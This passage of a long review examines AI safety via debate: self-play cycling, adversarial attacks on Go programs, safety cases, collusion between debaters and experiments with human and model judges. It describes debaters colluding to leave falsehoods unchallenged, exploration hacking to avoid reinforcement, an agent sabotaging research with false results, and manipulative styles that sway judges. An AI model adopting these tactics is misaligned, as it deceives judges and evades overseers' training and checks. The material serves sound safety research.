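*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learning rules that includes the model used for the toy game. A learner keeps a running score of how well each strategy would have done so far and favours the ones with high scores. A regulariser, which penalises extreme choices, stops it from relying entirely on the strategy with the highest score. The paper shows that if the game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every learning path repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point.

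The proof depends on two facts about the learners' scores. First, if learning starts from many nearby points, the cloud of points can change shape but keeps the same volume, so it can't shrink to a single point. Second, a measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant, which stops the paths from escaping to infinity. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares this constant distance to the energy of a physical system. A frictionless pendulum, whose energy also stays constant, keeps swinging for a similar reason.

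When no equilibrium uses every strategy, the players stop using the strategies that appear in no equilibrium but can keep cycling among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that these learning rules can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises, which they call "a fairly restrictive requirement". The second version of the toy game meets this requirement, but the first doesn't.

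Averaged over a full cycle, the mix of strategies equals the equilibrium mix. Each strategy's share ends the cycle where it began, so its average growth is zero, and so is its average payoff. Only the equilibrium mix gives every strategy a payoff of zero. Bluffing therefore averages 6.7 percent even in the cycle where it peaks at 80 percent, so the debaters can spend at most 13.3 percent of the time bluffing in more than half their debates. A randomly chosen checkpoint would probably be honest, but the developer wouldn't know whether it was.

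These theorems assume smooth learning over a fixed list of strategies. Debate training adjusts billions of weights in discrete steps, and Letcher and colleagues note that a game between neural networks may not have a Nash equilibrium. So the theorems don't show that debate training will cycle, but they do show that developers can't infer convergence just because the game is zero-sum or average performance is good.

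### When beating the last opponent isn't progress

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains when self-play can be expected to work. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, so an agent that learns to beat its previous version becomes stronger than all its predecessors. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, so an agent can keep beating its previous version forever without getting any better.

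They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each strategy has a rating, and the payoff between two strategies is the difference between their ratings. If the three strategies in the toy game are weighted equally, their ratings are their average payoffs, which are 0.23 for guarded honesty, −0.07 for bluffing and −0.17 for unguarded honesty. On ratings alone, guarded honesty would beat bluffing by 0.3. The cyclic part adds 0.5, giving the 0.8 in the table. It also adds 0.5 to bluffing against unguarded honesty and to unguarded honesty against guarded honesty, so unguarded honesty beats guarded honesty despite its lower rating.

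Guarded honesty would therefore come first in a league table, but training wouldn't settle on it. A cyclic part doesn't always prevent settling, though. When guarded honesty beats unguarded honesty by 0.1, the cyclic part is still 0.43, but the winners no longer form a cycle. Developers would also need to know about all three strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems inferior may belong to a cycle nobody has fully observed. If developers had seen only the two kinds of honesty, they might conclude that staying on guard was a mistake.

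*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games with perfect information, where both players can see everything relevant, but may cycle in games such as poker. Debaters can both read the whole transcript, which suggests that debate is a game of perfect information, like chess. However, Irving and colleagues note that limited models can make such a game behave like one with hidden information, because neither player can work out everything the other might do. They suggest letting each debater see its opponent's internal activations, which would also make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

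### Exploitable Go programs

Even in Go, strong self-play left serious gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and trained an adversary only to beat it, using less than 14 percent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into losing a large ring of stones. The researchers call this a cyclic attack because of the ring, not because of any cycles in training.

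KataGo beats human professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Many researchers had expected such loops to fade as players got stronger.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether better training could remove KataGo's vulnerability to the attack. KataGo's developer had been adding examples of the attack to its training since December 2022, and the resulting program defended well against the original adversary. But a newly trained adversary still won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching far more deeply than it needs to for superhuman play. Using a different type of neural network didn't help either.

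For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues also trained a defender against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new defender. With a moderate amount of search, the final defender beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. Yet a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent of games against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because an agent that only plays an identical opponent may stop exploring.

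This looks more like a failure to explore than cycling. In a pure cycle, the newest defender would start losing to some old adversary again, and that didn't happen. Developers can tell the two problems apart by playing each checkpoint against earlier ones, as researchers did with trained debaters in 2026, but they can detect unexplored weaknesses only by looking for new attacks.

Go is also an easier case than debate in one respect, because the rules always identify the winner correctly. A fallible judge therefore did not cause KataGo's weakness. In debate, the strategy missing from self-play might be the honest rebuttal that would defeat a common lie. If neither copy of the network ever tries that rebuttal, a debater can keep winning with the lie, even before a judge who would have accepted the correction.

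### Averaging, opponent pools and regularisation

Since average play behaves better than individual checkpoints, developers could try to deploy the average. Averaging the weights of several networks doesn't generally average their behaviour, so developers would have to save many checkpoints and pick one at random for each question. In the toy game, this would limit bluffing to 6.7 percent. The method depends on the game being zero-sum. In other games, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out, average play can satisfy the usual guarantee even when every strategy in it is always worse than some alternative. Scoring rules that aren't zero-sum, such as Demski's two-point penalty for refuted arguments, would therefore remove this protection.

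Another remedy is to train against a pool of earlier opponents, so that debaters keep meeting strategies they might otherwise forget. In the toy game, guarded honesty does 1.4 better than unguarded honesty against a bluffer and 0.1 worse against anyone else, so it is the better choice whenever more than one opponent in fifteen bluffs. If developers made 10 percent of opponents permanent bluffers, guarded honesty would always do better than unguarded honesty and would become the only stable outcome.

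This remedy is limited because the pool contains only lies that somebody has already found. The defenders in the Go arms race played 18 percent of their games against the latest adversary and were still vulnerable to new attacks. Irving and colleagues say that a pool isn't guaranteed to work and isn't always necessary, since the first version of AlphaGo used one and later versions didn't. Balduzzi and colleagues go further and train a whole population of agents, choosing opponents to encourage different styles of play. Their populations did much better than self-play in two games about dividing limited resources between several contests. In debate, each additional opponent would mean more debates to judge.

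Regularisation changes the learning rule itself. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that the usual kind doesn't stop the cycling, whichever regulariser each player uses. Letcher and colleagues instead propose a correction that adds a pull towards the centre of the rotation. In the game with payoff ab, one setting of the correction changes the update to 0.9a + 0.1b for Alice and 0.9b − 0.1a for Bob. After 100 steps, the players are less than a ten-thousandth of their original distance from the equilibrium. For neural networks, Letcher and colleagues prove only that the method finds stable points when training starts close enough to one, and the debaters can be dishonest at a stable point.

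Developers of language models often use a simpler pull, a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. This can also stop the rotation, but it changes where training settles. If a penalty of strength 0.1 pulls the players toward a = 1 and b = 1, they settle at about a = 0.11 and b = −0.09 instead of at zero. The penalty might keep debaters honest if the earlier model was honest, but their honesty would then be partly due to whatever made that model honest, not to debate.

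### What a safety case would have to establish

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that carries out AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre and learns through debate. The argument rests on four claims:

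1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting much higher.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three parts. An efficient pair of debaters that plays the equilibrium must exist. Training must have converged to a local equilibrium, where no small change to a debater's policy would improve its results. That equilibrium must also be global, meaning that no change of any size would improve a debater's results.

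*AI safety via debate* proposes checking for convergence by looking for diminishing returns from training and seeing whether the outputs seem reasonable. Diminishing returns are weak evidence when a network plays itself, because its total reward across both roles stays constant throughout training. Tracking each role's results separately could also mislead. In the toy game, unguarded honesty replaces guarded honesty slowly, so a developer might see a long flat stretch just before bluffing takes off. Tests against old checkpoints would be better evidence.

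The step from local to global depends on what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the debaters aren't missing strategies that would score much higher. Suppose both debaters always bluff. Each wins half its debates, and more training of the same kind changes nothing. They seem to have mastered the game, but a guarded, honest debater would beat them 90 percent of the time. Being good at the game implies honesty only if "good" means that no strategy does noticeably better, including those the debaters have never tried. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly that a model might avoid some strategies on purpose, but ordinary failures to explore would undermine the argument in the same way.

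The guarantee may also have to be precise enough to rule out even very small missed gains. The sketch is written with prover-estimator debate in mind, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem for that protocol holds only if the players come very close to their best replies. With the same values as before (ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 3), their combined shortfall can be at most about 0.00008, while the honest prover's expected payoff is only about 0.004.

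Nobody yet knows how to obtain such guarantees, and Buhl and colleagues describe this as a major gap. Their suggestions include training another model to predict the returns from further exploration, sampling many answers from a trusted model to see how much reward the debaters are missing, and holding Alice fixed while training Bob to beat her. If Alice's reward hardly falls in that last test, she probably wasn't overlooking much.

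Wang and colleagues essentially ran that last test on KataGo, which failed. The Go results also show that a pass is hard to interpret, because KataGo's defences held against every earlier attack in the arms race but failed when someone trained a new one. A developer who finds no attack using 3 percent of the original training compute can't rule out one that would take 5 percent.

Good exploration helps only if the judge rewards honesty. To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that works through every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each one. This would take far too long to run, so the developer has to argue that debate gives nearly the same answers and that those answers are mostly true. If the judge makes systematic errors, debaters that explore thoroughly will find more of them. An exploration guarantee would then show that the debaters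 are good at winning, but not that they are honest.

Cycling would also weaken the last two claims. Continued training can correct a model that drifts away from a stable equilibrium, but in a cycle it may only move the model into the next phase. The harm from a given average error rate also depends on when the errors occur. Suppose successful sabotage requires 20 bad actions within a run of 100. If the toy game's average of 6.7 percent applied to every run, the agent would take about 7 bad actions each time. If one run coincided with the peak of the cycle, the agent would take about 80. A safety case of this kind therefore needs to limit the error rate of the model in use at each moment, not just the average over training.

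## Whether two debaters could collude

Debate also fails if the debaters stop trying to beat each other. If Alice states a falsehood and Bob lets it pass, the judge never hears the objection that debate was supposed to produce. Debaters collude when they both hold back in this way to serve a shared interest.

### Why zero-sum players have nothing to agree on

The standard argument against collusion is that two debaters in a zero-sum game cannot both gain from a deal, since any deal that raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's. If each can win half their debates by arguing honestly, neither has a reason to accept a deal that leaves them winning 45 percent. The only deals left give each of them exactly half, which is no better than competing.

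In the toy game of truth-tellers and liars, two debaters who agree to defend the same falsehood each have a 0.5 chance of winning, but either could raise that chance to 0.8 by exposing the falsehood.

Rivals can often cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Two neighbouring shops might both keep their prices high because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Debaters might also remember earlier debates, but Irving and colleagues argue that this doesn't change optimal play. The rewards over 100 debates always add up to 100, so cooperating can't increase the total. Bob can secure an average of 0.5 by treating each debate as a separate game, so Alice can't threaten him with anything worse. If she promises to let him win later, she has to give up wins of her own.

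The argument is sound if each debater wants only to win. The equilibrium proofs depend on the same assumption, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover debaters who also care about something else.

### What a shared interest changes

Holland and colleagues describe a debater that tries to maximise Φ + λΨ, where Φ is its chance of winning, Ψ measures some other outcome, and λ is the weight it gives that outcome. In their example, a debater argues that a bridge is unsafe and picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame.

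They study an aim that only one debater has. Now suppose both debaters value the same outcome equally. If J is Alice's chance of winning, the payoffs are:

- Alice: J + λΨ
- Bob: (1 − J) + λΨ
- Total: 1 + 2λΨ

The total now rises with Ψ, so the debaters can gain something together.

To see how large the shared interest must be, let Ψ be 1 if a particular falsehood goes unchallenged and 0 otherwise. The other numbers come from the toy game.

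| | Bob exposes the falsehood | Bob defends it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice exposes the falsehood** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| **Alice defends it** | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 + λΨ, 0.5 + λΨ |

If both debaters defend the falsehood, each gets 0.5 + λΨ. A debater that breaks the agreement gets 0.8. The agreement therefore holds once λΨ reaches 0.3, that is, once each debater would give up 30 percentage points of its chance of winning to protect the falsehood. The agreement can hold in a single debate, without threats or promises about later ones.

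Joint honesty is still an equilibrium, because a debater that defends the falsehood alone gets only 0.2. If λΨ is 0.4, defending the falsehood does better than honesty only when more than three quarters of opponents also defend it. Debaters that start out mostly honest would therefore have no reason to switch.

Collusion is easier when debaters remember earlier debates. Suppose that after each debate there is a 90 percent chance of another, and that once either debater exposes the falsehood, both expose it in every later debate. A debater that breaks the agreement gains 0.3 − λΨ once and loses λΨ in each later debate, of which there are nine on average. The gain equals the expected total loss when λΨ is 0.03, a tenth of the earlier threshold. The argument that repetition changes nothing therefore also depends on the debaters wanting only to win.

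The hope that debate leads to truth depends on the debaters aiming only to win. Even a well-meant second aim could interfere, since two debaters that both wanted to avoid alarming people might both leave out a frightening fact. A shared desire for honesty would help, but debate was meant to work without assuming one.

Making the rewards add up to one doesn't guarantee that the debaters want only those rewards. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this the problem of inner alignment, which is whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on. Still, training rewards winning even if the debaters want something else. A debater gets 0.8 for exposing the falsehood and 0.5 for staying quiet, so training should weaken the agreement whenever a debater breaks it. Whether training also removes the shared interest depends on where that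 interest came from.

### Where a shared interest could come from

The same network usually plays both sides of a debate. Irving and colleagues write that if each debater could also see the other's activations, "the two agents become one agent competing against itself". Sharing weights doesn't by itself give the debaters a shared goal. If the network has learnt to win for whichever side it is playing, its two copies aim for opposite verdicts, just as two copies of a chess program playing each other aim for opposite results. But if the network has a goal for the world that doesn't depend on which side it plays, both copies share that goal.

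Copies can also predict each other. If Bob expects Alice to make the same choice he does, he compares both of them defending the falsehood (0.5 + λΨ) with both exposing it (0.5), so any positive λΨ is enough for collusion. After a debate in which Bob exposes Alice, however, the training update makes the network they share more likely to expose lies and less likely to tell them.

Debaters could also have a goal from earlier training. Buhl and colleagues imagine training a pretrained language model through debate, so both debaters would inherit any goals that model already had. Using two separate networks wouldn't solve this if both began as the same model.

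Debate training should weaken an inherited goal where pursuing it loses debates, but has little effect on the goal otherwise. Holland and colleagues prove that, in one debate protocol, a debater can pursue a private aim to a limited extent while barely reducing its chance of winning. Developers might even accidentally protect the goal if they penalise the model for differing too much from its earlier version.

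Hubinger considers whether developers could require debaters to care only about the current debate, though he thinks this might be hard to enforce. Such debaters wouldn't care what happens after the verdict, so they would have no reason to honour a deal for the sake of later debates. They could still share an interest in what the judge hears in the current one.

Debaters have a more direct reason to collude when they are rewarded for something other than the verdict. Irving and colleagues discuss rewarding both debaters when both act honestly. Because nobody can define honesty in advance, the debaters could earn the reward by telling matching lies. Kovařík and Carey warn of the same problem if both debaters are rewarded when both answers seem good, and describe the incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

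Training would strengthen this interest, because λΨ is now part of the reward. Even a small penalty per word, meant to keep debates short, gives both debaters a reason to leave out objections. Developers can fix this by giving Bob whatever they deduct from Alice, and vice versa, which keeps the total constant. Demski's penalty for refuted arguments has a milder version of the problem, because each refutation lowers the pair's combined score by a point.

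*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) deliberately drops the zero-sum rule. It describes competing debaters that misrepresent evidence and mislead the judge by sounding overconfident. It proposes instead that debaters fill gaps in each other's arguments, check claims against quotations and point out weaknesses on both sides. In the theory behind this proposal, each debater's payoff is how much information its message adds about the true answer.

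If both debaters were rewarded when the judge reached the true answer, they would share an interest in truth, and their cooperation would be welcome. But the developer would need to know the true answer to calculate that reward. If the developer based the reward on the judge's confidence instead, both debaters would gain by making the judge confident in any answer, true or false.

Draws are harmless if each debater receives 0.5, because the total is still one. If each received 0.6, both would score higher on average by drawing than by competing evenly, and training would lead them to arrange draws. Penalising both for an inconclusive debate, which Kovařík and Carey also mention, gives both an incentive to produce a clear verdict, whether or not it is right. In each case developers have to correct the reward, because training will only make the debaters better at obtaining it.

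A fair draw can help a dishonest debater even without collusion. Buhl and colleagues note that a dishonest debater can force a draw with an obfuscated argument. In the toy game, a draw would give it 0.5 instead of the 0.2 it gets when its opponent exposes it.

### Arguments that a model avoids trying

Training can end collusion between two debaters only if one of them sometimes breaks the agreement, because a reward for an argument that a debater never makes has no effect.

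Suppose training includes 10,000 debates about the protected falsehood. If a debater exposes it once in every 1,000 debates, training will contain about ten examples, each with an expected reward of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and exposing it should become more common. If a debater exposes it only once in a million debates, there is a 99 percent chance that training will contain no examples. The debaters could then keep defending the falsehood indefinitely, even though exposing it would earn a higher expected reward.

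This can happen by chance, as it seems to have with the Go programs, or through what Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. A model could do this only if it understood roughly how training changes it and had a goal that it put ahead of its current reward. In self-play, the same network argues both sides, so if it avoided the counterargument, neither side would make it.

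Developers could supply the missing arguments themselves. Irving and colleagues mention training debaters partly on statements written by people, which would give the reward something to reinforce. But this works only if a person already knows the objection, and debate is meant to find objections that people would miss.

Buhl and colleagues point out that developers can detect the problem without identifying a model's motives. A debater gives up 0.3 in expected reward each time it protects the falsehood, so the exploration guarantees they call for would rule out this kind of collusion as well as unintentional failures to explore. A shared aim that doesn't lower the debaters' reward would still go undetected.

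### Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

The best-known evidence that reward-seeking programs can learn to cooperate against others' interests comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates firms that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of its estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given the prices both firms charged last time. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and updates the estimate for the price it used.

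The pricing programs had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. Prices remained high with three or four firms, though lower than with two.

Pricing is not zero-sum, because two firms can both profit at their customers' expense. In the basic version of the model, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Its demand formula implies these profits per round:

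| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| First firm undercuts the monopoly price by charging 1.66 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

(The totals use unrounded profits.) Both firms gain from high prices, but each could gain more for one round by undercutting the other. Likewise, when debaters have a shared interest worth less than 0.3, an agreement benefits both, but either can do better by breaking it once. With a zero-sum reward and no shared interest, they would have no joint gain to protect.

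To test whether the programs had learnt to punish undercutting, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single round. The other firm cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The researchers concluded that the programs sustained high prices by punishing any firm that undercut its rival. They stressed that high prices alone would not prove collusion, because programs might charge too much if they failed to learn the best strategy.

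In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) later disputed the conclusion about punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same environment and found similarly high prices. They also confirmed that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But when they forced a firm to raise its price, its rival usually reacted in much the same way as it did to a cut. The reaction therefore looks less like punishment than a general tendency to return to familiar prices after any disturbance.

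The researchers then stopped the programs from learning and calculated each program's best plan against its usual partner. Switching to that plan would have raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. According to the paper, the collusion survived because the programs never tried the sequence of prices needed to earn this extra profit.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, most of the coordination disappeared. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The programs had adapted to their training partners and couldn't coordinate with programs they hadn't trained with.

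Other results also suggest that exploration matters. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports that Q-learning programs that explored enough showed no collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that programs learning only from the prices they charge can stay close to monopoly prices, while programs that also estimate the profit from untried prices compete.

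However, poor exploration may not explain every case. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies more advanced algorithms and finds that, in some runs, they learn collusive prices much faster than Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did. In these runs, each algorithm's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither could do better by changing only its own strategy.

These experiments are far simpler than debate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested programs that choose among 15 prices using tables with 225 rows, and they leave open whether deep neural networks would behave differently. The experiments still show that programs can, without communicating or intending to collude, reach an outcome that benefits them and harms others. This is a reason to worry about zero-sum debate, because two debaters could keep defending a falsehood that neither has ever tried to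 expose.

Developers could adapt the re-pairing test to debate by matching debaters from separate training runs. If a debater's new opponent raised objections that its usual opponent never had, the original pair had probably been overlooking those objections or holding them back. The test would miss a goal that both debaters had inherited from the same pretrained model.

### No direct test in debate

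No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether debaters trained against each other collude. Some critics concede early in training and stop conceding later, but a critic can concede because it agrees or is a weak debater, so this pattern is weak evidence about whether debaters collude.

The nearest recent test uses language models in a setting other than debate. *PROVE* (2026) compares ten models, as released, in a multi-agent environment. They colluded in 14 to 85 percent of episodes. Greater ability did not prevent collusion, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest task success and colluded in 82 percent. Training Qwen3.6-27B on fewer than 200 interactions reduced its collusion rate to 1 percent without making it worse at the task.

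This suggests that training can remove collusion when it targets it directly. But the researchers trained and tested the model in the same environment, and debate training would discourage collusion only indirectly, by rewarding a debater that exposes its opponent. To test whether that reward is enough, researchers could train a model to protect a known falsehood whichever side it plays, then train it through debate and measure how often it then exposes the falsehood.

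## Experiments with debaters that were not trained against each other

Most experiments on debate involve no debate training. Researchers take existing models, prompt them to argue, and compare a judge's verdicts with the known answers. The models' weights don't change, so no debater gets better at winning from one debate to the next.

These experiments can show whether hearing a debate helps a judge find the truth. In the toy game of truth-tellers and liars, both debaters telling the truth was the only equilibrium when the judge sided with a lone truth-teller more than half the time. Experiments with debaters that were not trained against each other can estimate that rate, but only for debaters that nobody has rewarded for fooling the judge. Most of these models have had earlier training that encourages honesty. They resemble the human experts in Boudreau and McCubbins's courtroom experiments,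 who told the truth more often than their pay gave them reason to. Training a debater to win could raise or lower that rate.

### Early results and hidden text

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018, using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two debaters competed to convince it. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them, so the pixels worked like the documents in Milgrom and Roberts's model of a court.

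In later experiments, debaters argued in natural language. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where a single debater argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive.

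Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text. Some of the gain therefore came from debaters giving the judge missing evidence, which is easier than helping a judge reason about evidence already available. Another 2024 study, by Kenton and colleagues, covered mathematics, coding and logic problems in which nothing was hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, debate on these problems offered little benefit over letting the judge answer alone, and could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

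### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who sees the whole problem. A strong model, as proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model, as critic, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer. Neither debater had to defend a position it disagreed with.

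The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The researchers scored each judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, accepting all of them gives a judge 75 percent accuracy but a macro-F1 of 43 percent.

The researchers also reviewed a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

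| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
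| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically clear, although the one for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because this was true in all five pairings, including those where debate failed. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show how much each matters separately. The researchers also acknowledge that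 five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Where debate worked, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. That is useful for training, because a judge who accepts a wrong solution rewards the model for it. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant who argued for its own solution still left judges doing worse than with debate, so the benefit didn't come just from using more computing power.

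The exchange of arguments had very little effect on the verdicts. When the researchers removed the rebuttals and showed the judge only the opening statements, 94 to 99 percent of verdicts stayed the same. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was also within three points of the critic's own, which suggests that the judge had in effect adopted the opinion of a better-informed critic.

The critic could give that opinion freely because it was not rewarded for disagreeing. Debate training rewards disagreement, so a critic trained that way might stop agreeing with correct solutions. The judges had relied partly on the critic's agreement.

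### Judges who start with a mistaken belief

A judge may also have a firm view before the debate begins. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct such views, in five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never flew will probably also believe a false statement about how the United States regulated them.

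About half the participants in each experiment began with the mistaken general belief. Each chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate group, a single consultant argued for one statement and answered questions. This made participants more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

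The improvement with debate is statistically significant, with 38 of the 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after. But if all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9 percent of the time, so the result doesn't firmly establish that these judges side with the truthful debater more than half the time. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve. But the researchers had deliberately recruited many people who were likely to be wrong, so other judges might do better.

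Participants who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Among those who judged a debate on the same statements they were asked about, 61 percent answered correctly. Among the 28 percent of participants who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75 percent did. Developers could reward debaters only for confident verdicts, but they would have to discard most debates. However, these debaters had not been trained to make judges confident, and a trained debater would have a reason to do so whether or not it was right.

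Carro and colleagues also combined individual answers into group votes. Majority voting gave 62.5 percent accuracy after the debate, and weighting each vote by confidence gave 65.3 percent. Individual answers were already about 61 percent correct, so voting added only a few points and most of the improvement came from the debate. In groups that discussed the question after reading the debate, accuracy did not measurably improve, going from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

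### Results with weaker models as judges

Language models gave much less consistent results. Without any instructions about what to believe, most of the larger models already chose the true statement at least 84 percent of the time. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, about what would be expected from guessing.

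The researchers also told some models to adopt a true or false general belief. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4 to 20 percent. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the models both to argue from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

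Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The models acting as judges had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so the debaters gave them little new information. Most of the human participants did not already know those facts.

Panels of models did no better with seven members than with three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of identical models, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than an incorrect one. In panels of different models, the reverse was true, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58 to 64 percent. The mixed panels also had more varied assigned personalities, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety helped.

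### How presentation affects human verdicts

A judge with no prior opinion can still respond to how a debater presents an argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) measured this with detective stories whose culprit the researchers knew. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a known bias, such as the tendency to mistake length for quality, without changing the facts of the story. They did this to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others.

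Each of 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the rewritten style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four biases tested ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of an ordinary attempt at manipulation, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had shifted the verdict of at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction.

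Participants who correctly identified which side had been manipulated chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Only 30 percent identified it. Participants were asked about manipulation after giving their verdict, so those who had rejected an argument may have been more willing to call it biased. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Telling judges what kind of evidence to look for might therefore help, although people who were already reasoning well may have mentioned physical evidence more often.

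Accuracy also differed with speaking order. Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. However, the experiment used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each, so this compares one pair of stories with another. The culprit may have been easier to identify in the pair where the culprit's accuser spoke first.

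The manipulative styles helped both true and false accusations, so training a debater to win before these judges would reward using them on either side. In self-play, both debaters would probably learn them. The effects might then cancel out, leaving the judge about as accurate as before, or they might obscure the evidence that distinguishes the two sides. The experiment can't show which would happen because only one debater at a time used a manipulative style, and only because it was instructed to.

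### Debaters that argue for what they believe

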